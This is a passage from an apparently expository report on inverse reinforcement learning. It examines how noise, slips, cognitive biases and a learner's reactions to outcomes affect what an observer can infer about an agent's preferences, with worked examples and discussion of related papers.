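Giles and Chan suspect that the Q-learner's improvement is partly because "more noise leads to slower convergence and more changes in behaviour", but they don't elaborate. On this account, slips make the learner take longer to settle on a policy. Until it does, its choices keep changing in response to what happens to it, and each change gives the observer new evidence about its preferences.

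This suspicion is plausible and fits their account of the random processes, in which a learner informs the observer through its changes in behaviour, but they did not test it. They measured how much the observer learned at each slip probability, but not how long each learner took to settle or how much its policy changed before then. A full explanation would also have to include why slips did so little to make the direct-evaluation learner more informative, though it learned on the same grid.

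The simulations also favoured the observer. It always had the correct value of β and, in the main comparisons, the correct learning rule. It could see every state and action, and each candidate θ specified the exact value of every outcome. It had to consider only 25 or 16 candidates, whereas a person's preferences could take a vast number of forms. Giles and Chan list larger problems, approximate inference and experiments on real people as future work. They also leave open whether their model suitably describes how people learn.

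### Related work since 2020

As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a replication of the result about slips. Several later papers study observers of learning agents, but they address different questions.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained a program to cross a 7 × 7 grid and recovered its reward function from recordings of its training. The first 750 of 5,000 training episodes were enough to show the rough shape of the reward function. This supports the claim that an observer need not wait for a learner to finish training. They did not vary noise, so the study provides no evidence about its effect, and they did not compare the learner with a stationary demonstrator.

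When Sivakumar and colleagues repeated the estimation ten times, the estimates varied least for the cells the program had visited most often, which suggests another way slips could help. Slips push a demonstrator into cells it would otherwise have missed, and so could give the observer evidence about more of the grid. Wider coverage can't fully explain the Q-learner's improvement, though, because slips also push a stationary demonstrator into more cells, and it became less informative.

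*Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) studies an observer who watches someone learn which of several slot machines pays best. The observer tries to recover the learner's current beliefs about the machines, not their true payouts. The paper's reason is that a learner acts on its beliefs, so without further information its actions can reveal nothing else about the rewards. Giles and Chan's observer has such information, because it sees where each action led and can work out the rewards under each θ.

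Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider a learner that chooses by the Boltzmann formula and whose estimates gradually approach the true values. An observer counts how often the learner has taken each action and works out which rewards would produce those proportions. They prove a limit on the observer's total error that is looser when the learner's estimates approach the truth more slowly, which seems to conflict with the idea that slow convergence helps.

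The button example shows why slow learning can mislead an observer who relies on counts. Suppose an apple is worth 1 unit more than a banana to an agent with β = 2. The agent presses the buttons at random 100 times while it is learning, then presses the apple button 88% of the time for another 100 presses. Overall, it presses the apple button about 69% of the time. An observer who assumed the agent had finished learning before the first press would conclude that an apple was worth only 0.4 units more than a banana. A longer learning period would lower the estimate further.

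Giles and Chan's observer would not make this mistake, because it expects the early presses to be random and gives them little weight. It can also use the order of the presses, which the counts leave out. The same slow learning could therefore give more evidence to an observer that models it and worsen the estimate of one that doesn't.

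## How noise in a fixed policy reveals strength of preference

Noise can make an agent's choices more informative even when the agent has nothing left to learn. A Boltzmann agent makes more mistakes when its options are close in value, so an observer can use its error rate to estimate how strongly it prefers one option to another, which perfect choices would not reveal.

### A worked example

Suppose an observer already knows that an agent prefers apples to bananas. The observer also knows β, and thinks it equally likely that an apple is worth 1 unit more than a banana or 3 units more. Under the Boltzmann formula, an agent for whom the gap is g picks the banana with probability

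e(g) = 1 / (1 + exp(βg))

With β = 1, the agent picks the banana 27% of the time if the gap is 1 and 5% of the time if the gap is 3. If it picks the banana once, the probability of the smaller gap rises from 50% to 85%. If it picks the apple, the probability falls only to 43%. An observer therefore learns more from a mistake than from a correct choice, but mistakes are rarer.

The uncertainty about whether an event with probability p will happen is h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits. An observer who doesn't know the gap expects a banana 16% of the time, so their uncertainty about the choice is 0.63 bits. If they knew the gap, their uncertainty would be 0.84 bits for a gap of 1 and 0.28 bits for a gap of 3, or 0.56 bits on average. Knowing the gap therefore removes an average of 0.07 bits of uncertainty about the choice. Mutual information is symmetric, so seeing one choice also removes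 an average of 0.07 bits of uncertainty about the gap.

The same calculation for other values of β gives:

| β | Error rate if the gap is 1 | Error rate if the gap is 3 | Information from one choice (bits) | Choices needed to identify the gap 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 42.6% | 0.002 | about 1,100 |
| 1 | 26.9% | 4.7% | 0.07 | about 25 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 0.01% | 0.02 | about 50 |
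| 10 | 0.005% | almost 0 | 0.00002 | about 51,000 |

At β = 0.1 the agent chooses almost at random whatever the gap is. At β = 10 it almost never errs, and even with the smaller gap it would pick the banana only about once in 22,000 choices. A choice gives the observer the most information at an intermediate β of roughly 1.2, where it provides about 0.076 bits.

The best level of noise varies from problem to problem, because the formula depends only on β times the gap. If the possible gaps were 0.1 and 0.3, the best β would be about 12.

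Noise makes a single choice less informative if the observer doesn't know which fruit the agent prefers. There are then four possibilities, or 2 bits to learn. One choice gives 1.00 bits if the agent has β = 10, because it settles which fruit the agent prefers, but only 0.44 if β = 1. After 50 choices, the first agent has still given 1.00 bits, while the second has given 1.96. Giles and Chan found a similar pattern in their random decision processes, where a higher β increased the information in each trajectory but reduced the total.

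### Other departures from rationality

Chan, Critch and Dragan test the idea on larger problems in *Human irrationality*, and they include biases that involve no randomness. They start from the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state for a perfectly rational agent:

V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], summing over all next states s′

The value of a state is what the agent can expect from its best action there, counting both the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state. They create eight kinds of irrational agent by changing one part of the equation at a time:

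| Part changed | Bias | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Boltzmann choice | It averages over actions, giving better ones more weight, and chooses by the Boltzmann formula |
| Probabilities | Illusion of control | It raises each probability to the power n and rescales, so a high n makes likely outcomes seem certain |
| Probabilities | Optimism or pessimism | It overestimates the chance of good outcomes, or of bad ones |
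| Reward | Prospect bias | It feels gains and losses on a logarithmic scale and can give losses extra weight |
| Sum | Extremal | It cares about the best moment of a trajectory more than the total |
| Discounting | Myopic discount | It uses too low a discount factor |
| Discounting | Myopic planning | It looks only h steps ahead |
| Discounting | Hyperbolic discounting | It discounts the near future steeply and the far future gently |

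In the experiments described here, the observer knows which bias the agent has and how strong it is. (With a wrong model, the observer can do worse than by not watching at all.)

The first experiment used 20 random decision processes with ten states and two actions. Three of the states gave rewards, each with four possible values, so the observer had 64 candidate reward functions, or 6 bits to learn. The observer saw trajectories of 3, 15 or 30 steps. With enough data, every bias except prospect bias had at least one setting at which the observer learned more than it did from a rational agent, and the advantage grew with longer trajectories. At 30 steps, the most informative agent was an optimist, followed by an agent with n = 0.1 and a Boltzmann agent with β = 10. An n of 0.1 is the opposite of an illusion of control, because the agent sees all possible outcomes as about equally likely.

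These results show that most biases can help at some settings, but not that bias generally helps. Many settings made the inference worse, especially the extreme ones. The statistical comparison also favours the irrational agents, because it used the best setting of each bias, chosen from the same simulations.

The second experiment used a 5 × 5 version of Frozen Lake much like the one in Giles and Chan's paper, with a fixed slip probability of 0.2 and a penalty of 10 for falling into the hole. The results were similar, and individual policies show why. When the farther reward was worth 4, a rational agent took the long way round the hole to reach it, whether the nearer reward was worth 1 or nothing. An agent that planned only five steps ahead went for the nearer reward if it was worth anything, so its behaviour revealed whether that reward had any value. A Boltzmann agent with β = 100 behaved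 more like a rational agent when both rewards were worth 4 than when both were worth 1, because its mistakes lost it more reward when the rewards were larger.

Only the Boltzmann agent reveals its preferences through random error. The short-sighted agent follows a fixed rule that depends on a reward the rational agent can ignore. Noise is therefore one of several ways to make behaviour vary more with the reward function, and an observer learns about the reward function from this variation.

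The third experiment, a driving simulation, shows this most clearly, because the driver made no random errors. The driver was trying to merge between two slower cars while keeping up its speed. The observer had to infer which of four possible weights the driver gave to speed. The driver planned 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead, carried out the first step, then planned again.

| Planning horizon | Information gain, as published | Information gain in bits, out of 2 |
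|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.696 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.562 | 0.81 |
| 7 | 0.004 | 0.006 |

(The published figures seem to use natural logarithms, because each gain and the log loss that goes with it add up to ln 4.)

With a horizon of 7, the driver merged in much the same way whatever the weight. With a horizon of 3 or 5, a driver who cared enough about speed went off the road to overtake the car in front. The gains are what we would expect if two of the four weights led to overtaking at a horizon of 3 and the weights split three to one at a horizon of 5. So the observer learned little more than which of two groups the weight belonged to.

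A second inference method, which produces a single best estimate of the reward weights, also did better with the shorter horizons. The cosine similarity between the estimated and true weights was 0.999 for a horizon of 3, 0.940 for 5 and 0.350 for 7, where 1 means the estimated weights are in exactly the right proportions. The method's task was easier in this test because its search started at the true weights.

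### Two proofs and their limits

Chan, Critch and Dragan also prove that a rational agent can be as uninformative as possible in cases where an irrational one reveals everything.

Their Proposition 1 concerns deterministic agents. If one action always gives a reward of θ, a positive number, and every other action gives none, a rational agent takes the rewarded action whatever θ is, so its policy contains no information about θ. Another agent could use its policy as a code, with a different pattern of actions for each value of θ. An observer who knew the code could then read θ off the policy. This shows that acting well and being informative are different goals, but a real agent is unlikely to encode θ this way by accident.

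Proposition 2 makes the same comparison with a Boltzmann agent. There is one state and two actions. The first action gives a reward of θ, a positive whole number, and the second gives 0. A rational agent always takes the first action, whatever the value of θ. A Boltzmann agent takes it with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−βθ)), which is different for every θ, so an observer who knows this probability exactly also knows θ exactly, however many possible values there are.

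However, the observer needs to know the agent's whole policy, including the exact probability of each action. A real observer sees only individual choices and must estimate the probabilities from them. With β = 1, an agent with θ = 10 errs about once in 22,000 choices and one with θ = 11 about once in 60,000. An observer would need several hundred thousand choices to tell them apart reliably.

Proposition 2 also holds for every positive β, even one so high that the agent would never err in a lifetime. It cannot show that intermediate noise is best, because the peak in the worked example comes from limited data. The simulations are better evidence because their observer had at most 30 steps.

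The size of θ matters to the observer even if the best action in the original environment is always the same, because the environment may change. A further proof in the paper's appendix shows this with a change that attaches a risk of losing 1 unit to the good outcome. The gamble is then worth taking only when θ is large enough, so an observer who had learned only which action was best before the change would not know whether to take it.

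### A careless agent or a weak preference

In the first table, an agent with β = 1 and a gap of 3 errs 4.7% of the time, and so does an agent with β = 3 and a gap of 1. The worked example succeeds only because the observer knows β.

*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) gives a short proof that β and the scale of the rewards are always confounded in this way, as Pitis also notes. It avoids the problem by setting the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1. β is then well defined relative to that range, but an observer still cannot tell how much the agent cares about the range as a whole. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (Li and Xu, 2026) likewise treats the amount of noise as fixed in advance and estimates only the utilities.

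The observer can still learn the ratios between reward gaps. Suppose an agent picks apples over bananas 95.3% of the time and pears over plums 73.1% of the time. The logarithms of the odds are 3 and 1, so the reward gap between apples and bananas is three times the gap between pears and plums, whatever β is. These ratios are often enough, because multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best. However, they can't show that one person wants apples more than another person does.

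Even the ratios can be inferred only if β stays the same across decisions. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which concerns preference data for training language models, allows the noise to differ between prompts. An observer can then infer only each reward gap divided by the noise for that prompt. A 73% preference on one prompt and a 95% preference on another could come from the same reward gap with different amounts of noise.

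Economists have similar models for human choices. In *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026), for example, the amount of noise can depend on how variable the gambles' payouts are. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) discusses models in which randomness depends on how hard two options are to compare, as well as on how far apart they are in value. Someone choosing between two long insurance contracts may often pick the worse one because they cannot work out the difference, even if a lot of money is at stake. An observer who assumed a constant β would conclude that they hardly cared which one they got.

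### The shape of the errors

Sanborn and colleagues review studies of gambles that support the idea that people err less when more is at stake. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) write that people judge more accurately as the difference between two stimuli grows, and call this one of the most robust facts in psychology. They cite experiments showing that the pattern holds for favourite colours as well as for brightness and loudness.

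To infer the gap in value between two options from an error rate, the observer must assume a curve that relates them, and the choice of curve matters most when errors are rare. The Boltzmann formula is equivalent to adding random noise to each option's value, where the difference between the two noise terms follows a logistic distribution. Another common model, the probit, uses a normal distribution instead. Suppose an agent errs 26.9% of the time on one pair of options and 4.7% on another. The second gap is 3 times the first under the Boltzmann formula and 2.7 times under the probit. If the second error rate were 0.0045%, the ratios would be 10 and about 6.4.

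Without an assumption about the noise, an observer can't tell which option an agent prefers. Suppose an agent likes tea better by 1 unit on three days out of four, and likes coffee better by 7 units on the fourth. It chooses tea 75% of the time, although coffee is worth 1 unit more to it on average. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that nobody can check assumptions about the noise directly, because utility is unobservable. They describe a dataset that appeared to count against standard expected-utility theory if the noise was assumed to be constant, but fitted the theory well if the noise could vary.

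Alós-Ferrer and colleagues solve this by recording how long each choice takes, because people usually decide faster when the options are further apart. In the tea and coffee example, the choices of coffee would be the quick ones. They prove that if an agent chooses tea more often, and the choices of coffee are not too much faster, then tea must be worth at least as much on average, whatever the distribution of the noise. Specifically, among the choices made within any given time limit, coffee must never outnumber tea. The result assumes that response times become shorter as the difference in utility grows, but the observer doesn't need to know by how much.

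Noise has a related benefit in statistics when only the sign of each number in a large table is observed. Without noise, multiplying the whole table by any positive constant leaves every sign the same, so the sizes of the numbers can't be recovered from the signs. If random noise is added before the signs are recorded, small numbers change sign more often than large ones, which makes it possible to recover their sizes. *An overview of low-rank matrix recovery from incomplete observations* (2016) calls this a "dithering" effect, and *High Dimensional Statistical Estimation under Uniformly Dithered One-bit Quantization* (2022) describes the noise as indispensable.

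Noise reveals strength of preference only if it enters before the comparison. If something flips a fixed share of the signs afterwards, the flips don't depend on the size of the numbers. Random choice at a constant rate and misreading by the observer both flip signs in this way, so neither reveals strength of preference.

### What a noisy policy leaves open

A decision that leads to further decisions creates another ambiguity, which remains even if the observer knows β and has unlimited data. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly what an observer can infer in this case. Their agent gets a bonus, weighted by λ, for keeping its choices random, so its best policy follows the Boltzmann formula with β = 1/λ. They assume the observer knows λ.

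They prove that for any such policy, π, one can pick any value v(s) for each state and find exactly one reward function that fits both:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers. This leaves n numbers unknown, one for each state.

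The folk lover in the music app gets 2 units from a record and nothing from giving up or from opening the archive. A second listener gets 1 unit from a record, −1 from giving up and 0.9 from opening the archive, perhaps because they enjoy browsing. In the archive, both listeners prefer a record to giving up by 2 units. Being in the archive is worth 1 unit less to the second listener, or 0.9 after discounting, but the 0.9 they get from opening it exactly offsets this. So the two listeners will always make the same choices with the same probabilities.

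This kind of change to a reward function is called potential shaping. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that two reward functions lead to the same Boltzmann policy only if they differ by potential shaping or by moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing its average. Many more reward functions can explain an optimal policy. As Cao and colleagues note, any function that gives a positive reward to the best action in each state and zero to every other action would do so. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the results to problems with continuous states and actions. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves a similar result for noisy agents that discount the future inconsistently but foresee their own changes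 of mind.

An observer can resolve the ambiguity by watching agents act on the same preferences in two different situations. Cao and colleagues show that observing behaviour under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, can be enough to determine the rewards up to a constant. If both listeners became less patient and γ dropped to 0.5, the archive would be worth only 0.5 units less to the second listener after discounting. The 0.9 units from opening it would exceed that difference, so the second listener would start to open it more often than the first.

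### Learning the pattern of errors from examples

An observer could learn how people make mistakes from examples where their goals are already known, instead of assuming a model of error. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trained a neural network on examples of behaviour paired with the true rewards, then used it to infer rewards from new behaviour. This method doesn't require a model of how the demonstrator makes mistakes, but the new demonstrator must make the same kinds of mistakes as those in the examples.

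They tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target. Some demonstrations were noisy, with the arm heading for a random place instead of the target on a fixed share of its steps. Others were wrong in a consistent way. In the most extreme of these, the arm went to the target's mirror image across a central point. To score the inferred rewards, they trained a new robot on them and measured how close it got to the true target.

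The method still performed well when the arm headed for a random place on 87% of its steps, even with a single demonstration. It did substantially better with the consistent errors, although it normally received 100 noisy demonstrations for each task and only one with consistent errors. The paper attributes the difference to whether the errors are invertible, meaning that an observer can work back from the behaviour to the goal. An arm that always goes to the mirror image of the target reveals the target completely, while one that always went to the central point would reveal nothing about where the target is.

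This fits the results from the driving simulation, where a driver that made no random errors became more informative by planning badly. It doesn't count against the idea that noise can reveal strength of preference. The random movements happened at a fixed rate and the task was to find a location, so there were no strengths of preference to reveal.

Schwarzer and colleagues also tested the method on a grid problem with six kinds of demonstrator, each with and without Boltzmann noise. The method recovered nearly all the available reward in every case. The observer received each demonstrator's whole policy, as in Proposition 2, so it did not have to estimate probabilities from a limited number of choices.

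The method's main drawback is the amount of data it needs. The reaching experiments normally used 1,280 training tasks, each with 100 demonstrations or fewer and 10,000 states labelled with their rewards. On a harder version of the task, in which the arm circled a point opposite the target, the new robot covered 93% of the distance to the target on average. With 80 tasks and 100 labelled states in each, the average fell to 50%. Labels are easy to produce in a simulation, but producing them for people would require knowing what someone wants in hundreds of situations before the inference begins.

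### Slips and a fixed policy

Uncertainty in the world can also reveal strength of preference, even if the agent always acts optimally. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) considers a doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. If the tests were always conclusive, every doctor would make the same decisions, and an observer would learn nothing about how they weigh missing a heart attack against treating someone who isn't having one. When tests are inconclusive, a doctor who worries more about missing a heart attack will treat at a lower probability. Suppose one doctor treats patients whose chance of a heart attack is at least 20%, and another treats only those whose chance is at least 50%. An observer could distinguish the two by seeing what each does with a patient whose chance is 30%, since only the first would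 treat.

The observer needs more decisions when fewer of them fall near the doctor's threshold. Laidlaw and Russell prove that the number needed grows in proportion to 1 / (pε), where ε here is the error the observer will accept in the estimated threshold and p measures how common cases near the threshold are. Halving either the acceptable error or the share of borderline patients doubles the number of decisions needed.

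On a slippery grid, an agent can't be sure where a move will take it. It has to decide how close to a hole it will go for a larger reward, and its route may show how much it values that reward.

Slips can also move a Boltzmann agent closer to the most informative level of noise. In the earlier example, where β = 10 and the gap is either 1 or 3, each choice gives an observer only 0.00002 bits about the gap. Slips that the agent knows about multiply the gap between its buttons by 1 − 2ε, so at ε = 0.44 it chooses as if β were 1.2, and each choice gives the observer 0.076 bits.

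So slips could in principle make even an agent with a fixed policy more informative. In Giles and Chan's grid, however, slips appeared to help only the Q-learner. The stationary demonstrator and both learners choose by the Boltzmann formula, so the formula alone doesn't explain why slips would affect them so differently. The Q-learner's improvement must also depend on how it learns.

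## What a learner's reaction to an outcome reveals

An agent that has finished learning already knows that the apple button sometimes delivers a banana, so getting a banana gives it no reason to press a different button next time. A learner is still forming its estimates of the buttons, so each fruit changes them and may change its next choice. An observer who sees which fruit the learner gets and what it presses next therefore has evidence of whether it liked the fruit. Pressing the same button again suggests that it did, and switching suggests that it didn't.

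This works even when the fruit came out by accident, because the agent still has to decide what to do after tasting it.

### Two presses

Giles and Chan work out the simplest case exactly. The demonstration has two trajectories, each a single press of the apple or banana button. They specify which fruit the agent prefers but not by how much, so this report assumes that the favourite fruit is worth +1 and the other −1, and that β = 2. The learner uses direct evaluation. Its estimate for each button starts at zero, and the first result from that button replaces it.

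1. The learner presses a button at random. This press carries no information about its tastes.
2. A fruit comes out. The learner's estimate for that button becomes +1 if it likes the fruit and −1 if it doesn't. Its estimate for the other button is still 0.
3. The learner presses again. It repeats its first choice with probability σ(β) if it liked the fruit and 1 − σ(β) if it didn't, where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) is the logistic function. With β = 2, these probabilities are 88% and 12%.

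Suppose the first fruit was an apple. If the learner repeats its press, the probability of "apple lover" rises from 50% to 88%, and if it switches, the probability falls to 12%. Either way, the remaining uncertainty is h(0.88) = 0.53 bits, where h(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p. The observer therefore gains 1 − h(σ(β)), or 0.47 bits.

The slip probability, ε, does not appear in this formula. Slips affect which fruit comes out, but the observer can see the fruit, and the learner's reaction to an apple is as good a test of its tastes as its reaction to a banana.

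The stationary agent knows ε from the start. An apple lover values button A at 1 − 2ε and button B at −(1 − 2ε), so it presses A with probability σ(2β(1 − 2ε)), which falls to one half at ε = 0.5.

| Slip probability ε | Stationary agent, two presses (bits) | Learner, two presses (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.47 |

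The learner becomes the more informative of the two at an ε of about 0.32. This crossing point hardly moves for any β up to about 5. (Above ε = 0.5 the stationary agent becomes informative again, because it knows that the buttons now usually deliver the opposite fruit and presses accordingly.)

The choice of +1 and −1 as the fruits' values affects the amount of information more than it affects the crossing point. If the fruits were worth 1 and 0, a learner that got the worse fruit would rate both buttons at 0 and choose at random. The learner would then give the observer only 0.13 bits, but it would still overtake the stationary agent at an ε of about 0.34.

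### More than two presses

Slips first weaken the evidence at the third press. Suppose an apple lover presses A, gets an apple, presses A again and gets a banana. Its average for A is now 0, the same as its estimate for B, so its third press is random and carries no information. The same happens whenever the first two results are inconsistent about which button delivers which fruit. The chance that they are consistent is (1 − ε)² + ε², which is 1 when there are no slips and one half when ε = 0.5. On average, the third press provides half as much evidence at ε = 0.5 as at ε = 0.

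"Evidence" here means the average change in the log odds in favour of the true θ, measured in nats if the logarithms are natural. This quantity has no upper limit, whereas mutual information in this example can't exceed 1 bit.

At ε = 0.5, both buttons deliver each fruit half the time. The learner's estimates shrink towards zero and its choices become almost random, but an observer who keeps a complete record keeps gaining evidence. To calculate how much, let D be the learner's estimate for A minus its estimate for B after n presses.

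- Each estimate is the average of about n/2 results, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. Its variance is about 2/n, so D has an average of 0 and a variance of about 4/n.
- The observer also runs a simulated learner with the opposite tastes. It has received the same fruit with all the rewards reversed, so its difference is −D.
- The real learner presses A with probability σ(βD), and the simulated one with probability σ(−βD). A press of A changes the log odds in favour of the true θ by βD, and a press of B changes them by −βD. The average change is βD × tanh(βD/2).
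- When βD is small, this is approximately β²D²/2. Replacing D² with its average, 4/n, gives 2β²/n nats for the next press.
- Adding these terms gives a total that grows roughly as 2β² ln n.

This approximation describes the growth for large n, not the total, because it assumes that βD is small and that the learner presses both buttons about equally often, and neither is true at the start. With β = 2, the learner's second press gives the observer about 1.5 nats on average, but the approximation gives 8. By the hundredth press, βD is typically about 0.4 and the approximation is good. Between the hundredth and thousandth presses, the observer gains about 18 nats, which multiplies the odds in favour of the truth by tens of millions.

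A stationary agent at ε = 0.5 would never provide any evidence, but the learner does because it keeps reacting to runs of luck. If button A has recently delivered a few more apples than B, an apple lover will press A slightly more often than a banana lover would. These differences are far too small to notice in any one press, and an observer who only counted presses would miss them.

At ε = 0.5 the evidence grows only logarithmically. At any other slip probability, the learner's estimates for the two buttons settle at different values, and the evidence eventually grows in proportion to the number of presses. At ε = 0.4, a settled agent with β = 2 supplies about 0.3 nats per press, so after a thousand presses it has supplied several times as much evidence as the learner can at ε = 0.5. The example explains why a learner can remain informative when slips are common, but not why slips would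 make Giles and Chan's Q-learner more informative, since slips never have that effect in this example.

### When switching means approval

Repeating a choice does not always mean the agent liked the outcome. Suppose an agent that likes apples presses button B, and an apple comes out by accident. A learner that credits its last action for the apple will press B again. A learner that knows how the buttons work, and was only unsure whether it liked apples, will now press A, because A is the button that usually gives apples.

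Psychologists call these two kinds of learning model-free and model-based, and they use a "two-step task" to tell them apart. *Hunger improves reinforcement-driven but not planned action* describes a version in which people choose between two rockets, each of which goes to one planet 70% of the time and to the other 30% of the time. On the planet, they choose between two aliens, each of which may pay out. If a rare journey ends in a reward, a model-free learner picks the same rocket again, while a model-based learner switches to the rocket that usually goes to that planet. *Devaluation and sequential decisions* describes a test based on this difference. A reward makes model-free learners more likely to repeat their first choice whichever planet they reached, but it makes model-based learners less likely to repeat it after a rare journey.

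The difference matters to Giles and Chan's result because all of their learners are model-free and never work out where their actions lead. Suppose a model-based learner knows ε but has not tasted either fruit. After getting an apple worth +1, an apple lover values the apple button at 1 − ε and the banana button at ε, a gap of 1 − 2ε. With β = 2, the observer gets 0.47 bits from the learner's second press when there are no slips, 0.11 bits at ε = 0.3 and none at ε = 0.5, so slips reduce the information just as they do for the stationary agent.

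An observer who is wrong about how the agent learns can also infer the opposite of its real preference. At ε = 0.3, the model-based apple lover that got an apple from B has a 69% chance of pressing A next. If it does, an observer who took it for a model-free learner would conclude that it dislikes apples. The two kinds of learner respond differently only after a slip, so this mistake becomes more common as slips become more frequent.

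### Rewards that a settled agent hides

When ε = 0.5, the stationary agent's policy is the same whatever it prefers. Giles and Chan also built a larger environment with this property. They started with an arbitrary reward function for a process with four states and three actions, then applied potential shaping three times. This gave the observer four candidate reward functions that all lead to the same Boltzmann policy.

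Giles and Chan ran ten simulations of 500 trajectories each. When the observer watched the stationary agent, the probability it assigned to the true θ stayed at 25%. When it watched a direct-evaluation learner at β = 5, that probability rose to 100%. The result shows that a learner's behaviour can reveal θ when a stationary agent's does not. It doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary tasks, because they designed the environment so that a stationary agent would not reveal θ.

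The folk lover and the browser from the earlier music example, whose settled choices are identical, show where the extra information comes from. In the archive, the folk lover gets 2 units from a record and nothing from giving up, while the browser gets 1 and −1. Now suppose that both are direct-evaluation learners who start with estimates of zero and have β = 1. Their chances of playing a record on their next visit to the archive are:

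| What the listener has tried in the archive | Folk lover | Browser |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% |
| Only playing a record | 88% | 73% |
| Only giving up | 50% | 73% |
| Both | 88% | 88% |

Giving up costs the browser 1 unit but costs the folk lover nothing, so only the browser reacts to it. Once each listener has tried both options, the gap between their estimates is 2 units for either one, and the observer can no longer tell them apart. All of the evidence comes from the period when they had tried one option but not the other. (If outcomes vary by chance, the two learners' estimates can stay different for longer.)

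A learner compares the results of actions it has tried with what it expected from those it hasn't, so what an observer can infer from its reaction to an outcome depends on knowing what it expected at the start. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that adding a potential-based shaping reward has the same effect on a Q-learner as changing its starting estimates. The proof compares two learners that have the same experiences, one that receives the shaping reward and one that instead starts with each state's shaping potential added to its estimates. Every update changes both learners' estimates by the same amount, so within each state their estimates differ by the same constant for every action. Boltzmann choice depends only on the differences between the estimates in a state, so both learners always choose each action with the same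 probability.

In the app, the browser behaves exactly like a folk lover who arrived in the archive expecting 1 unit from either option. After playing a record, that folk lover would compare 2 units with an expected 1 and play another with 73% probability. An observer who doesn't know what the listener expected cannot distinguish a browser with no expectations from a folk lover who expected 1 unit, no matter how many sessions they watch.

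*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for this equivalence unrealistically strict, because they require the learners to have had the same sequence of experiences. This objection is fair if the aim is to predict how fast two separate programs will learn, but it matters less here because the observer feeds the same recorded trajectories to every simulated learner.

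### When the observer can't see the outcome

The learner's immunity to slips in the two-press example depends on the observer seeing the fruit. If a screen hides it, the observer sees only which buttons the agent pressed. With no slips, the screen makes no difference, because the observer knows that A delivers apples. As slips become more common, the observer is less sure which fruit the agent was reacting to. With β = 2 and rewards of +1 and −1, the information from the learner's two presses falls from 0.47 bits at ε = 0 to 0.16 at ε = 0.2, 0.07 at ε = 0.3 and zero at ε = 0.5.

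The agent's tastes, the outcome and the next choice are linked, and an observer who knows two of them can often infer the third. *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain* (Collette, Pauli and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people can infer the outcome from the other two. The 43 participants first learned the food preferences of two other players, one with tastes like their own and one with different tastes. They then watched each player choose between slot machines that delivered these foods, but never saw which food came out. On a third of the trials, the participants chose a machine themselves.

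Participants picked their own best machine about equally often whichever player they watched, although copying the player with different tastes would have led them to food they disliked. A model in which participants worked out what each machine delivered fitted their choices better than models based on imitation, including one that could reverse the other player's preferences. People can evidently infer hidden outcomes from a learner's choices if they already know the learner's tastes.

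An observer may also see the kind of outcome but not its value, like Giles and Chan's observer. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) simulates a robot in this position. The robot helps a person who gives too much weight to losses and misjudges probabilities. It looks for reward values that would explain the person's past choices, corrects for the bias, and chooses an option itself.

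The benefit was small, even though the robot had an exact model of the person's bias. When the riskier option was better, the person averaged 82 units alone and 84 with the robot, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.058). A player without the bias earned 100. When the safer option was better, the bias happened to help, and the robot's correction lowered the average from 161 to 159.

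### Helping someone whose rewards are hidden

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a harder case, in which the observer doesn't see the outcome. A person repeatedly tells a robot which of several options they want, each with an unknown average payoff. The robot makes the final choice and may pick a different option. The person sees what the robot picked and receives the reward, while the robot sees only the requests and its own choices.

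The robot's success depends on regret, which is the reward lost by not always choosing the best option. The team is "consistent" if its average regret per round falls to zero over time.

A robot can easily help a person who already knows the payoffs. Suppose one option pays 1 unit 80% of the time and the other pays 1 unit 40% of the time, and the person knows this but requests the better one only 70% of the time. The robot can pick whichever option the person has requested more often. Chan and colleagues prove that the expected regret then stays below a fixed limit, about 4.8 units in this case, however long the game goes on. But for an ordinary player who has to discover the payoffs, there are some payoffs for which expected regret keeps growing with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

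The same robot can fail with a learner. Suppose one option has a known reward, and the other is better on average but gives a low reward the first time. The person asks for the known option, the robot picks it, and the person never learns anything more about the other. Each further request strengthens the robot's mistaken belief that the known option is better. Chan and colleagues prove that this happens with positive probability when the person always requests the option with the best average so far.

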